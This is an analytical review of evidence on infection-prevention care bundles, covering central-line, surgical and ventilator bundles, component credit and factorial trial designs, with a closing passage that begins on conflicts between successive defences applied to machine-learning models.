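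*Impact of a Multimodal Infection Control Intervention on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Chung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Korean hospital that began a programme of training, weekly rounds and feedback. The hospital had less to gain from the basic practices, because recorded compliance with hand hygiene, barriers and chlorhexidine was 100% both before and after the programme began. The infection rate was 3.92 per 1,000 line-days before and 4.20 after (ratio 1.07, interval 0.58 to 1.98). Chung and colleagues emphasise that infections had been rising by about 9% a month before the programme and then began to fall. Patients were also sicker in the later period, which should have pushed the rate up. But the trend is based on 42 infections in three years, and a rate that has climbed for 18 months may well fall without any intervention.

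The Korean figures also show that "100% compliance" can fall far short of complete prevention. Staff avoided the femoral vein in only 68% of insertions before the programme and 74% afterwards. Compliance with the rules for maintaining lines after insertion fell from 97% to 92%, although the auditors may have been checking more closely. Staff may also be more careful while being directly observed.

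In Canada, Zhou, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The adoption and compliance to central line-associated bloodstream infection insertion and maintenance*, compared intensive care units with and without a bundle programme between 2009 and 2022:

| Type of unit | Infection rate with a bundle relative to no bundle | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, mixed patients | 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Adult, cardiovascular surgery | 0.81 | 0.63 to 1.05 |
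| Neonatal | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Paediatric | 1.57 | 1.27 to 1.96 |

The seemingly alarming paediatric result needs caution because, from 2016 onwards, the group without a bundle contained only one hospital. The favourable results need as much caution. Units joined the bundle group when they adopted a bundle, so that group contains more of the later years. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for time or type of hospital, so any general decline in infections would make bundles look more effective. Only 9 of the 33 adult units with a bundle checked whether staff complied with it, so for most of them "with a bundle" means little more than having a policy.

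*Bundle implementation for reduction of central venous catheter associated bloodstream infections* (Rosenvald, de Barros and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in paediatric intensive care. More than half of the studies reported that infections fell by over 50%, though none eliminated them and most had weak designs. The reviewers regard the consistency of the improvements as support for bundles. It is some support, but studies that share a design can share its bias, and units where a bundle failed may be less likely to publish.

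A bundle probably reduces infections in units with high infection rates and inconsistent practice. The 52% reduction in the six better studies is a reasonable estimate for those units, though it could be too high. There is little reason to expect a reduction of that size in a unit that already follows most of the bundle's practices and has few infections.

### Reliable delivery or synergy

A bundle could work because its components strengthen one another, or because staff start carrying out practices that would each have worked on their own. In principle, compliance data could distinguish these explanations.

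If staff deliver each of five components 95% of the time and their lapses are independent, only 77% of patients receive all five. How much this matters depends on how well four components work without the fifth. Suppose each component prevents a fifth of the infections the others don't prevent, so all five reduce 100 infections to 33. The table compares this with an extreme form of synergy, in which the full set has the same effect but an incomplete set has none.

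| Each component delivered | All five delivered | Infections left if components work independently | Infections left if only the full set works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 59 | 98 |
| 90% | 59% | 37 | 60 |
| 95% | 77% | 35 | 48 |
| 99% | 95% | 33 | 36 |

If the components work independently, most of the benefit comes from making patchy care fairly reliable. Raising compliance with each component from 95% to 99% prevents only two more infections. The IHI's target of 95% for the complete bundle would then be stricter than patients need, though it might still be a good way to make a team reorganise its work. If the components work only as a full set, the same improvement prevents 12 infections and the target makes clinical sense.

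The all-or-none score can even mislead. Suppose each component reaches 95% of patients, but the lapses all fall on the same patients, perhaps those who need a line in an emergency. Then 95% of patients would get every component and 5% would get none. Full compliance would be 95%, compared with 77% if lapses were independent, but if the components work independently, there would be slightly more infections, 36 instead of 35.

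Compliance data do not establish how much it matters to carry out every part of a bundle. Lavallée and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.37 in three studies where compliance reached 95%, against 0.82 where it was lower. Completeness could matter a great deal, but the high-compliance studies measured different outcomes, including deaths and surgical infections as well as central-line infections. Hospitals that reach 95% are probably also better run in other ways.

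*Improving placement of central venous catheters* reports that a project in 22 hospitals raised compliance with its line-insertion bundle from 77% to 94%, and infections fell by 84%, from 1.53 to 0.24 per 1,000 line-days. The rise in full compliance can't explain the whole drop. Even if insertions that followed the whole bundle never led to infection, and incomplete ones stayed as risky as before, cutting incomplete insertions from 23% to 6% would reduce infections by only about 72%. Either the incomplete insertions also improved, or something else did, such as later care of the lines or the way hospitals counted infections.

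Padilla Fortunatti (2017), in *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection*, reported that infections in a Chilean unit fell from 3.48 to 1.52 per 1,000 line-days, although compliance with the line-maintenance bundle was only 63%. If incomplete maintenance had been useless, infections would have had to fall by nearly 90% among patients who received complete maintenance. It seems more plausible that partial delivery also helped, or that some of the fall had another cause.

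Comparing bundles by number of components also gives evidence against strong synergy. Lavallée and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.64 for bundles with three components and 0.67 for those with five. If each added component strengthened all the others, longer bundles should do better. But longer bundles might contain weaker components or have lower compliance, and the comparison was between different bundles for different conditions.

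Reliable delivery is therefore the better-supported explanation, but what makes delivery reliable is less clear. Bou Hamdan, Hatahet and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to enhance nurses’ adherence to central line-associated bloodstream infection prevention bundles*, found that education, leadership and audit all improved compliance, though no randomised trial had tested them. Counting infections may itself help. The French guideline *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* suggests that units have fewer catheter infections when they belong to a surveillance network, partly on the basis of two studies in which rates fell after units joined one.

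Many hospitals combine several of these methods, but there is no compelling evidence that using more of them works better. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* (Squires, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) reached this conclusion after examining 25 systematic reviews of attempts to change what health professionals do. Two of the reviews, one of them using 208 studies, tested statistically whether the effect grew with the number of components, and neither found that it did. In a third, computer reminders improved care by a median of 5.7% when used alone, but by only 1.9% when added to other measures. This resembles redundancy, where each method mostly prevents lapses that another would have prevented anyway.

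Eight reviews compared combined and single methods directly, and only four favoured the combinations. Most of this evidence came from counting how many studies had positive results, regardless of how large the effects were. Hospitals may use more methods on the habits that are hardest to change, which would make combinations look worse than they are. Researchers also have no agreed way to count components, so a checklist with a nurse who enforces it could count as one method or two.

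Squires and colleagues studied ways to change clinicians' behaviour, whereas the five central-line practices act on the microbes. A hospital might need all five practices but only one good method of getting staff to follow them. A direct test would give one group of units the whole bundle and another group only its best component, with the same leaders, checklists and feedback in both. None of the studies described here did that, so even a convincing reduction compared with usual care does not show how much the other four practices add.

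## Which components deserve the credit

Hospitals vary in which practices they follow reliably. If some intensive care units clean the skin but neglect the daily review, and others do the reverse, comparing their infection rates might show how much each practice contributes. This is weaker evidence than a trial of the whole bundle against its best component, but researchers can collect it by surveying hundreds of hospitals.

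### Surveys of American intensive care units

*Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* (Furuya, Dick and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 250 US hospitals. Infection control managers reported which practices each unit had a written policy on, whether anyone checked compliance, and how often staff complied. The researchers compared these answers with infection rates, which were available for 312 units and averaged 2.1 infections per 1,000 line-days. They treated hand hygiene as a general feature of the hospital, which left four bundle components.

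Merely having a policy on the bundle was not associated with infection rates, and neither was compliance below 95%. The table gives estimates for compliance of 95% or more, adjusted for hospital and unit characteristics.

| Practice carried out at least 95% of the time | Change in infections per 1,000 line-days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier precautions | −0.42 | −1.82 to 0.98 |
| Chlorhexidine | +0.35 | −0.96 to 1.66 |
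| Choice of site | −0.62 | −1.68 to 0.45 |
| Daily review | −0.71 | −1.55 to 0.14 |
| At least one of barriers, site and review | −1.03 | −1.86 to −0.20 |
| All components | −0.32 | −2.17 to 1.54 |

No component had a significant effect by itself, and neither did compliance with all of them. Compliance with at least one of the three did have a significant effect, and in the model it would lower an average unit's rate from 2.72 infections per 1,000 line-days to 1.69, a fall of 38%. Furuya and colleagues suggested that a unit might reduce infections as long as it performs even one practice meticulously, which would make the components largely redundant.

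However, "at least one" includes units that carried out two or three practices well, and those units may account for much of the difference. The estimate for all components uses a comparison group that includes units that complied with some components and presumably already had part of the benefit. It also depends on very few units, since only 91 checked compliance with the bundle and only 35 of those reached 95%. At the average infection rate, the interval runs from eliminating infections to raising them by nearly three-quarters. This is compatible with a large benefit from the remaining components or with none, so the estimate is not evidence for or against redundancy. *Breaking down the CLABSI bundle*, a blog post by a colleague of one of the researchers, also attributed the missing effects to small numbers.

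The researchers had reasons to run the analysis without chlorhexidine, such as its weaker action against some bacteria and fungi. But leaving out the only component with an unfavourable estimate also strengthened the result for the others. The researchers also counted missing compliance figures as low compliance, so the units with "no" component may include some that practised well but kept poor records.

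Units with high compliance did not have less pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which supports a specific effect of line care. If these units were simply better run, or reported all their figures too favourably, one might expect their pneumonia rates to be lower as well.

*Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infection Reduction and Bundle Compliance in Intensive Care Units* (Furuya, Dick and colleagues, 2016) followed up the 2011 survey with far more data, covering 984 units in 632 hospitals. Excellent compliance with just one component was associated with 23% fewer infections (rate ratio 0.77, interval 0.64 to 0.92), and excellent compliance with all five was associated with 33% fewer (0.67, interval 0.59 to 0.77). These results favour the full bundle, a conclusion the 2011 survey was too small to support.

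If both ratios use the same comparison group, units with all five components had about 13% fewer infections than units with one. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of roughly 30% fewer to 9% more, though a shared comparison group would narrow it somewhat. So the other four components probably add only a little.

If five components worked independently and each removed 23% of the infections that the others left, together they would leave 27% of infections, but the survey found 67%. The components may be redundant, preventing many of the same infections. Reaching 95% on any practice may also be partly a sign of a careful unit, in which case one component gets credit for many other things the unit does well. The comparison units probably also carried out most practices some of the time, which would shrink every difference. A survey is not enough to distinguish these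 explanations, because nobody assigned the practices to the units.

### The PROHIBIT trial

In *Prevention of hospital infections by intervention and training (PROHIBIT)*, a European trial, van der Kooi, Sax and colleagues (2017) randomised 14 hospitals in 11 countries to a programme on inserting central lines, a programme on hand hygiene, or both. All the hospitals first spent at least six months only recording infections and practice. Each quarter after that, three more hospitals started their assigned programmes. The insertion programme came from the University of Geneva Hospitals and had a 20-item checklist, so it was itself a bundle. The hand-hygiene programme followed World Health Organization recommendations.

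| Programme | Hospitals | Infections per 1,000 line-days, before and after | Hazard ratio, adjusted for patients and lines | Hazard ratio, also adjusted for time trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand hygiene | 4 | 2.0 and 0.9 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.74) | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.87) |
| Line insertion | 5 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.81) | 1.16 (0.63 to 2.16) |
| Both | 5 | 5.3 and 1.3 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.47) | 0.47 (0.27 to 0.83) |

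(The paper's own table swaps the first two ratios in the fourth column. The version here follows its text, which fits the unadjusted results better.)

Infection rates fell by 1.1 in hospitals with only the hand hygiene programme, by 0.6 in those with only the insertion programme, and by 4.0 in those with both. The fall with both programmes is larger than the other two combined, which looks like strong synergy in absolute terms, but these hospitals started at a rate of 5.3 and so had far more infections to prevent. They still finished with the highest rate of the three groups.

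Using the ratios avoids that problem, and the synergy disappears. If the two programmes acted independently, their joint ratio before the adjustment for trends would be 0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27, close to the observed 0.33. Before the adjustment, both programmes together also did better than hand hygiene alone (0.33 against 0.46), but after it they did worse (0.47 against 0.37). The intervals overlap widely in both cases, so PROHIBIT does not show whether the combination beats its best component.

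The adjustment matters so much because infections may already have been falling before any programme began, by about 7% a quarter (ratio 0.93, interval 0.84 to 1.02). At that pace they would fall by about 25% in a year without any intervention. The trend is uncertain, and some hospitals had only two quarters of baseline data to estimate it from. The draw also put the insertion group at a disadvantage, because it received four of the five hospitals with low starting rates and many of its patients were having planned heart surgery. Its ratio of 1.16 has an interval wide enough to include both a 37% reduction and a doubling of infections, so the result does not show that careful insertion does nothing.

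The groups also differed less in practice than their assigned programmes did. The average score on the insertion checklist rose from 69% to 92% in the insertion hospitals, but also from 66% to 85% in hospitals assigned only to hand hygiene. Most of the rise in the hand hygiene hospitals seems to have been under way before the programme started. Hand hygiene also improved in the insertion hospitals, from 51% to 62% of the occasions that called for it. When the untargeted component improves too, each single programme's results include some of the other component's effect, so the combination seems to add less than it really would.

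The investigators had expected this. According to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, they considered it unethical to stop hospitals from improving other practices. They acknowledged that they could not formally separate the effects of the two programmes.

After adjustment for trends, hand hygiene improved by 6 percentage points in hospitals with both programmes and by 18 in those with the hand hygiene programme alone. Van der Kooi and colleagues say that some of the hospitals with both put line insertion first because of budget cuts, low staffing and heavy workloads. A combined programme may therefore contain a weaker version of each component, and readers cannot tell this from the hazard ratio for "both".

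The compliance data favour insertion practice, although hand hygiene does better in the trend-adjusted comparison between groups. Each additional percentage point of compliance with the insertion checklist was associated with about 3% fewer infections, and this held after adjustment for differences between patients. For hand hygiene the figure was about 1%, and the association disappeared after adjustment except in the hospitals assigned to hand hygiene alone. The researchers had only quarterly averages for each hospital and advise caution about the size of these associations. This evidence does not justify ranking the two programmes.

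### Factorial trials of skin care and dressings

After the baseline period, every group in PROHIBIT was due to get at least one programme. A factorial design includes a group that gets neither. In a 2×2 trial, researchers randomise each patient to get component A or not, and also to get B or not. Half of the patients with A then get B, and so do half of those without A. Comparing everyone who gets A with everyone who doesn't gives the average effect of A, and the same patients can be used to find the average effect of B. Comparing the four groups also shows whether A works differently when B is present.

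*Chlorhexidine-alcohol versus povidone iodine-alcohol antisepsis for catheter-related infection prevention* (Mimoz, Lucet and colleagues, 2015) reports CLEAN, a trial in 11 French intensive care units. It compared chlorhexidine with povidone iodine, both in alcohol, and tested whether scrubbing the skin with detergent first made a difference. The 2,349 patients formed four groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of antiseptic and scrubbing.

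There were 0.28 catheter-related infections per 1,000 catheter-days with chlorhexidine, against 1.77 with povidone iodine (hazard ratio 0.15, interval 0.05 to 0.41). Scrubbing the skin made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.03, interval 0.57 to 1.88), though that interval is wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. Bacterial growth on the catheters was more common than infection, so the estimate for it is more precise. Its ratio for scrubbing was 1.10 (interval 0.89 to 1.35), which is consistent with a reduction of 11% at most. A hospital could reasonably stop scrubbing skin that isn't visibly dirty.

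The evidence is therefore stronger for skin antisepsis than for the other central-line practices discussed here. Chlorhexidine was the one component with an unfavourable estimate in the 2011 survey, but almost all the units surveyed had a policy of using it, so there were few others to compare them with. One weakness of CLEAN is that CareFusion, which makes the chlorhexidine product, helped to fund it. Another is that staff could see which antiseptic they were using, although the people who judged the infections could not.

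The ratio of 0.15 measures the gain from choosing a better antiseptic when the other precautions are already in place. Doctors wore full barriers and covered every patient with large drapes, and the trial's rules encouraged them to remove lines that were no longer useful. Ho, in *A multimodality approach to prevent catheter-related bloodstream infections*, points out that infections were much rarer than planned even with povidone iodine, which suggests that these other precautions were working. Ho thinks they probably matter more than the choice of antiseptic. That may be right, but CLEAN could not test it because the trial had no patients without these precautions.

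An average effect can hide an interaction. If scrubbing helped patients on povidone iodine and harmed those on chlorhexidine, its average effect might be zero. Goudet, Timsit and colleagues (*Comparison of four skin preparation strategies to prevent catheter-related infection*, 2013) therefore planned to test for an interaction first, and to analyse the antiseptic and the scrubbing independently only if they found none. Mimoz and colleagues later reported the two effects separately, which implies that the test found no interaction. But the chlorhexidine patients had 0.28 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, so there can have been only a handful of infections to compare between scrubbed and unscrubbed skin, and the test could easily have missed a large interaction.

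*Chlorhexidine-Impregnated Sponges Reduce Catheter-related Infections* (Muder, 2009) reviewed an earlier 2×2 trial, led by Jean-François Timsit, that had the same problem. Of the 1,636 patients in seven French units, half had a sponge containing chlorhexidine under the dressing, and staff were to change the dressings every three days or every seven. The sponge reduced major infections from 1.4 to 0.6 per 1,000 catheter-days (hazard ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.93). Changing dressings every seven days instead of every three had little effect on bacterial growth.

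Timsit's team found no interaction between the sponge and the schedule, but the trial had only 29 major infections. If these had been split evenly between the two schedules, and the sponge had shown the same relative effect on both, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two effects would have run from about 0.2 to 4.6. The sponge could have worked several times better on one schedule than on the other without the trial detecting it.

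Staff had to replace loose or soiled dressings early, so the number of changes differed little between the two schedules, as NEJM Clinician noted. The median was four per catheter on the three-day schedule and three on the seven-day one. As in PROHIBIT, assigning a component at random did not ensure that the groups received very different care.

*Chlorhexidine plus alcohol versus povidone iodine*, a later 2×2 trial of 1,000 patients, tested antiseptics together with newer devices for peripheral catheters, which go into smaller veins, usually in the arm. It found no significant interaction either. These trials found no evidence that skin-care measures strengthen one another, though each was too small to exclude moderate synergy. None tested the full set of central-line practices, and ethics committees would probably not let researchers omit hand washing or sterile gloves to run such a test.

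### Dividing eight prevented infections

Even with perfect data on every combination of components, someone would have to decide how to divide the credit among them. In the earlier example, a ward has 10 infections per 1,000 line-days with neither practice, 6 with A alone, 5 with B alone and 2 with both, so A and B together prevent 8.

| How to count the credit | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the practice to a ward that has neither | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9 |
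| Remove the practice from a ward that has both | 5 − 2 = 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

A ward that can adopt only one practice should use the top row and choose B. A ward that has both and may drop one should use the middle row, which shows that dropping A would lead to three more infections. If either practice alone would prevent the same infection, as can happen when each prevents a fixed set of infections, that infection is counted twice in the top row and not at all in the middle row.

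The bottom row uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation among players in a game. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount it adds. If A comes first, A gets 4 and B gets 4. If B comes first, B gets 5 and A gets 3. The credits sum to 8 in either order, so the averages do too. In effect, the rule splits the shared infection equally between A and B.

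Epidemiologists use the same averaging for the causes of disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a proposal by Eide and Gefeller, using chronic cough as an example. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust is credited with the remaining 10.0%. Dust would be credited with more if it were counted first and some of the cases attributed to smoking also depended on dust.

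In general, if v(S) is the total effect of a set of components S, the credit for adding component j to that set is

v(S with j) − v(S).

*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives this formula for risk factors. The same component can get different credit depending on what is already in place. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* recommends averaging over all orders of the factors so that the result doesn't depend on which one comes first.

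Five components can be arranged in 120 orders. For longer lists, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders. This saves computing time, but the calculation still needs an effect for each combination that appears in those orders. Five components have 32 combinations, and hospitals have good data on very few of them. A statistical model would have to estimate most of the effects, so the credit each component gets would depend heavily on the model's assumptions about synergy.

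The Shapley average is a reasonable way to divide credit among components, but it can be a poor guide to which ones to keep. Suppose two antiseptics each prevent the same six infections. Each gets a credit of 3, although a ward could drop either one without any more infections. If it dropped both, all six infections would occur.

### Why shares can exceed 100%

In the top row of the table, A's credit is 50% of the total effect and B's is 62.5%, which add up to 112.5%. A model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 explains why sums above 100% are to be expected.

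In Rothman's model, a case of disease occurs when a complete set of conditions comes together. He called each condition a component cause and the complete set a sufficient cause. (A component cause helps produce an infection, unlike a component of a bundle, which is meant to prevent one.) One sufficient cause of a central-line infection might consist of staphylococci that survived on the skin, a drape that slipped during insertion, and a line left in two days longer than the patient needed. If any one of these had been absent, that infection would not have happened.

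Better antisepsis would have prevented the infection, so we can give it full credit. The same is true of better draping and earlier removal of the line. If every infection on the ward arose this way, each measure could prevent 100% of them, and the shares would add up to 300%. The total has no upper limit, because a sufficient cause can have any number of component causes.

Shares of this kind measure how many infections each practice would have prevented on its own, so the same infection can count towards several shares. Even if skin antisepsis could prevent 60% of infections, the other practices might also be able to prevent most of those same infections.

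The model also explains redundancy in physical terms. Two practices overlap to the extent that they remove different conditions from the same sufficient causes, even if they act in completely different ways. In the example, once either the sterile drape or the daily review has prevented the infection, the other adds nothing. Synergy arises when a patient faces two sufficient causes at once, one that only the drape would block and another that only the review would block. Only the two practices together protect that patient.

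### Designs for many components

Factorial trials usually summarise each component by its main effect, which is its average effect over all settings of the other components. In the ward example, A prevents 4 infections without B and 3 with it, so its main effect is 3.5, the same as its Shapley credit. With three or more components the two can differ, because a main effect weights all combinations of the other components equally, while Shapley's rule equally weights all orders in which the components could be added.

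The interaction is the gap between A's two effects, which was 1 on the difference scale. It is harder to estimate than a main effect because it compares two differences, each based on only half of the patients. As a rule of thumb, detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes about four times as many patients.

The number of combinations also doubles with every added component, so seven components give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A full factorial experiment would estimate seven main effects, 21 interactions between pairs, and 99 interactions among three or more components. Most researchers doubt that many of those 99 are large, so a fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset of the 128 combinations.

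With seven components, 16 combinations are enough to estimate the main effects. The researcher switches four components on and off in all 16 possible ways and sets the other three by fixed rules. For example, the fifth component might be on only when an odd number of the first three are on. Each component is then on in half of the combinations, and its main effect can be estimated separately from any interaction between two components.

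Testing fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. Suppose the first three components are barriers, chlorhexidine and choice of site, and the fifth is the daily review. If the first three worked only as a complete set, the review would be on every time that set was complete, and the analysis would attribute a quarter of the set's effect to the review even if the review did nothing. The 21 interactions between pairs are also mixed together in groups of three, so a researcher could see that one of the three pairs interacts without knowing which. A design this small is suited to finding the strong components, but it is a poor test of the claim that a bundle works only as a whole, because it assumes that most of the interactions behind that claim are absent.

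In hospitals, even 16 versions of care would be hard to teach and keep apart. Factorial experiments are more practical for the support around a bundle, such as checklists, supply carts, feedback and visits from senior staff, where leaving one out is ethically acceptable. Linda Collins and colleagues developed the multiphase optimisation strategy, which often uses these experiments, for behavioural programmes. Researchers choose candidate components and a constraint, such as the cost per patient, then test the components and assemble the best package that meets the constraint. Finally, they compare that package with a control group in an ordinary randomised trial.

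This strategy assumes that staff can deliver the components separately and that main effects and simple interactions are enough to predict how the chosen package will perform. The final trial tests part of that prediction, but it compares the package with its best component only if the control group receives that component.

Analysts can use component network meta-analysis to seek similar answers from existing trials. If one trial tested A, another A with B, and a third B with C, a statistical model can estimate a separate effect for each component. The standard version assumes that effects add up on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to assuming Bliss independence. Analysts can add terms for synergy, but only where enough trials have tested the relevant combinations. They must also assume that the trials are alike in other respects, such as how sick the patients were.

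Research on skin antiseptics shows how trials of different combinations can help separate the effects of their components. In CLEAN, the chlorhexidine came in isopropyl alcohol and the povidone iodine in ethanol, so the difference in alcohol could have contributed to the result. *Chlorhexidine vs Povidone-Iodine and Incidence of Catheter-Related Infections*, a network meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials with 11,985 catheters, compared products that combined these ingredients differently. Infection rates were lower with chlorhexidine than with povidone iodine. They were also lower with isopropyl alcohol than with ethanol, and when the chlorhexidine concentration was 1% or more. Some of the benefit that CLEAN attributed to chlorhexidine may therefore have come from the isopropyl alcohol.

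The 59 studies of the central-line bundle that Marang-van de Mheen and van Bodegom-Vos pooled all concerned the same five practices. No model can separate the effects of components that always appear together, so another 59 such studies would make the estimate of the bundle's effect more precise without showing which of the five practices produced that effect.

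## When combining interventions makes things worse

If two practices in a bundle prevent the same infections, the second is wasted effort but does patients no harm. Some other combinations leave patients worse off. In one randomised trial, patients who received five practices together had nearly twice as many infections as patients who received usual care.

### A surgical bundle that increased infections

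Anthony, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating an evidence-based bundle for preventing surgical site infection*, randomised 211 patients at a US veterans' hospital who were about to have planned surgery on the colon or rectum. Half were to receive the hospital's usual care. The other half were to receive five practices, each with some evidence behind it:

- no mechanical bowel preparation (emptying the bowel before surgery, usually with strong laxatives)
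- warming before and during the operation
- extra oxygen during the operation and immediately afterwards
- less intravenous fluid during the operation
- a wound protector, which shields the edges of the cut

Among the 197 patients analyzed, 45% of the bundle group had a surgical-site infection within 30 days, against 24% of the usual-care group (P = 0.003). The staff who judged the infections did not know which care each patient had received. Most of the excess was superficial infections of the cut (36% against 19%). After adjusting for other risk factors, Anthony and colleagues estimated a 2.49-fold increase in risk (interval 1.36 to 4.56). That figure is probably an odds ratio, because 45% is only 1.9 times 24%.

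One of the five practices may be harmful. In *Do surgical care bundles reduce the risk of surgical site infections*, Tanner, Padley and colleagues (2015) suspect that the choice of practices was at fault, because the evidence for several of them was limited or conflicting. They also describe the bundle as removing oral antibiotics. Surgeons often give these with bowel preparation, so a hospital that drops the preparation may also stop giving a useful drug. Another team in their review first omitted bowel preparation, then switched partway through to using it with oral antibiotics.

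The practices may instead have done harm only in combination. For example, extra oxygen can help a wound only if enough blood reaches it, and giving less fluid might reduce that flow. But if the fluid restriction had only cancelled the oxygen's benefit, infections should have stayed near 24%. To explain 45%, the combination would have to cause damage that none of its parts causes alone, which is possible but a stronger claim than that one practice was a mistake.

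Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. If the bundle had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about three of every 1,000 trials. Chance could still have made a smaller harm look larger, particularly since the trial ended early.

Something unusual about the hospital might also have contributed. The blog post *A surgical site infection enhancement bundle?* notes that even the usual-care group's infection rate was far above the roughly 4% to 9.5% reported in national surveillance of colon surgery. But Tanner and colleagues cite independent measurements of 15% to 30%, so the hospital's rate is less unusual than that comparison suggests. A high background rate would also affect both groups and, as the blogger argues, should if anything have given a good bundle more infections to prevent.

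Anthony and colleagues concluded that the effect of combining practices can't be predicted, even when each practice has been tested individually. Their trial doesn't quite show this, since one bad practice would have produced the same result. To tell the explanations apart, they would have needed more groups, such as patients who received the other four practices but kept their bowel preparation. Their recommendation that hospitals test bundles before adopting them holds whichever explanation is right.

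Other surgical bundles have done much better. Tanner and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 8,515 patients and found infections in 7.0% of patients with a bundle and 15.1% without (relative risk 0.55, interval 0.39 to 0.77). Anthony's trial was the only randomised one, and most of the others were before-and-after comparisons, which tend to exaggerate the benefit. Three more studies lacked the data for pooling. One was too small to support a conclusion, and infection rates did not change in the other two.

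The pooled result is also weak evidence about Anthony's five practices. No two studies used the same bundle, and differences between the studies accounted for 84% of the variation in results. Most bundles shared a core of well-timed antibiotics, suitable hair removal, blood sugar control and warming. Only warming was among Anthony's five, so those bundles could prevent infections even if Anthony's caused them.

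Two studies in the review offer evidence on whether adding practices generally does harm. In the study by Waits and colleagues, infection rates fell steadily from 17.1% among patients who received one practice to 2.1% among those who received six. Patients who received more practices may have been healthier or treated at better hospitals, and only 87 patients received six. Still, these figures don't suggest that surgical practices usually interfere with each other. Pastor and colleagues saw no such benefit. Infections affected 18.9% of their earlier patients and 19.4% of their later ones, although compliance had improved.

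### Removing a component from the ventilator bundle

Hospitals have more evidence about which component may be at fault in the bundle for patients on ventilators. Its usual aims include preventing pneumonia. *A program for sustained improvement in preventing ventilator associated pneumonia* describes a version from an intensive care unit in São Paulo with four components: raising the head of the bed, pausing sedation daily to see whether the patient could breathe unaided, giving drugs to prevent blood clots, and giving drugs to prevent stress ulcers (bleeding sores in the stomach). Many hospitals added mouth care with chlorhexidine, the skin antiseptic from the central-line bundle.

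In 2016 a team led by Michael Klompas used past patients' records to estimate the effect of each component separately. Earlier studies had linked stress-ulcer drugs to pneumonia and chlorhexidine mouth care to higher mortality, according to the blog post *Disaggregating the Benefits of Ventilator Bundle Components* (2016). Klompas's team found the same associations. The table shows the estimates that Mosetti, a hospital physician in Miami, highlighted in a summary of the study.

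| Component | Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorhexidine mouth care | Ventilator-associated pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.27 to 1.14 |
| Chlorhexidine mouth care | Infection-related complications of ventilation | 0.60 | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Chlorhexidine mouth care | Death while on the ventilator | 1.63 | 1.15 to 2.31 |
| Stress-ulcer drugs | Ventilator-associated pneumonia | 7.69 | 1.44 to 41.10 |

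2 Minute Medicine's *some components of ventilator bundles may not improve patient outcomes* notes that pauses in sedation and trials of unaided breathing were associated with fewer deaths. Some components of the bundle therefore seemed to help patients and others seemed to harm them, and a single figure for the whole bundle would have averaged these effects.

A hospital that counted only pneumonia would have considered chlorhexidine a success. Even the apparent fall in pneumonia may not be entirely real, because the diagnosis is subjective. *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia* (Klompas, Branson and colleagues, 2022) warns that an intervention can lower the recorded rate by reducing the bacteria in a patient's airways without preventing any true pneumonia. Many US hospitals reported large falls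 in pneumonia over two decades, but an independent federal audit found stable rates between 2005 and 2013.

The 2016 estimates don't prove harm either, because the components weren't assigned at random and sicker patients may have received more of some of them. The interval for stress-ulcer drugs is so wide that the estimate of 7.69 means very little. Later randomised trials were more reassuring. In the CHORAL trial (2021), led by Craig Dale, Canadian intensive care units replaced chlorhexidine with a different mouth-care routine at randomly assigned dates, and mortality did not change significantly. In Deborah Cook and colleagues' REVISE trial (2024) of about 4,800 ventilated patients, a stress-ulcer drug reduced serious bleeding compared with a placebo and did not increase pneumonia.

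The two components therefore deserve different treatment. Stress-ulcer drugs have a benefit unrelated to pneumonia. Chlorhexidine mouth care may have caused harm and had no clear benefit that patients would notice, so removing it made sense even if it caused no deaths. In their 2022 guidance for US hospitals, Klompas and colleagues listed it as "not recommended" and added daily toothbrushing to the practices that every hospital should adopt.

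Such guidance has to undo years of habit. *The Impact of Care Bundles on Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia (VAP) Prevention*, a review published a year later, found that chlorhexidine mouth care was the second most common component in the bundles it covered, after raising the head of the bed. A bundle's rules can also make a bad component harder to drop. In São Paulo, a nurse checked the bundle every weekday and stepped in whenever staff had missed something. Under all-or-none scoring, staff have as much reason to deliver a useless or harmful component as a good one, and a hospital that sensibly leaves it out scores zero.

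### Conflicts between changes to an AI model

When developers alter the same AI model several times, a later change can weaken the effect of an earlier one, even if each works well alone. This happens because every change acts on the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

By 2024, researchers had documented that combining defences can make things worse in image classifiers. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe two causes. One is that a defence may rely on something that a later defence removes. For example, some owners watermark a model by training it to give a set answer whenever a hidden pattern appears in an image, so that they can recognise stolen copies. But an attacker could plant a hidden pattern in the same way, and a defence designed to remove such patterns may also remove the watermark.

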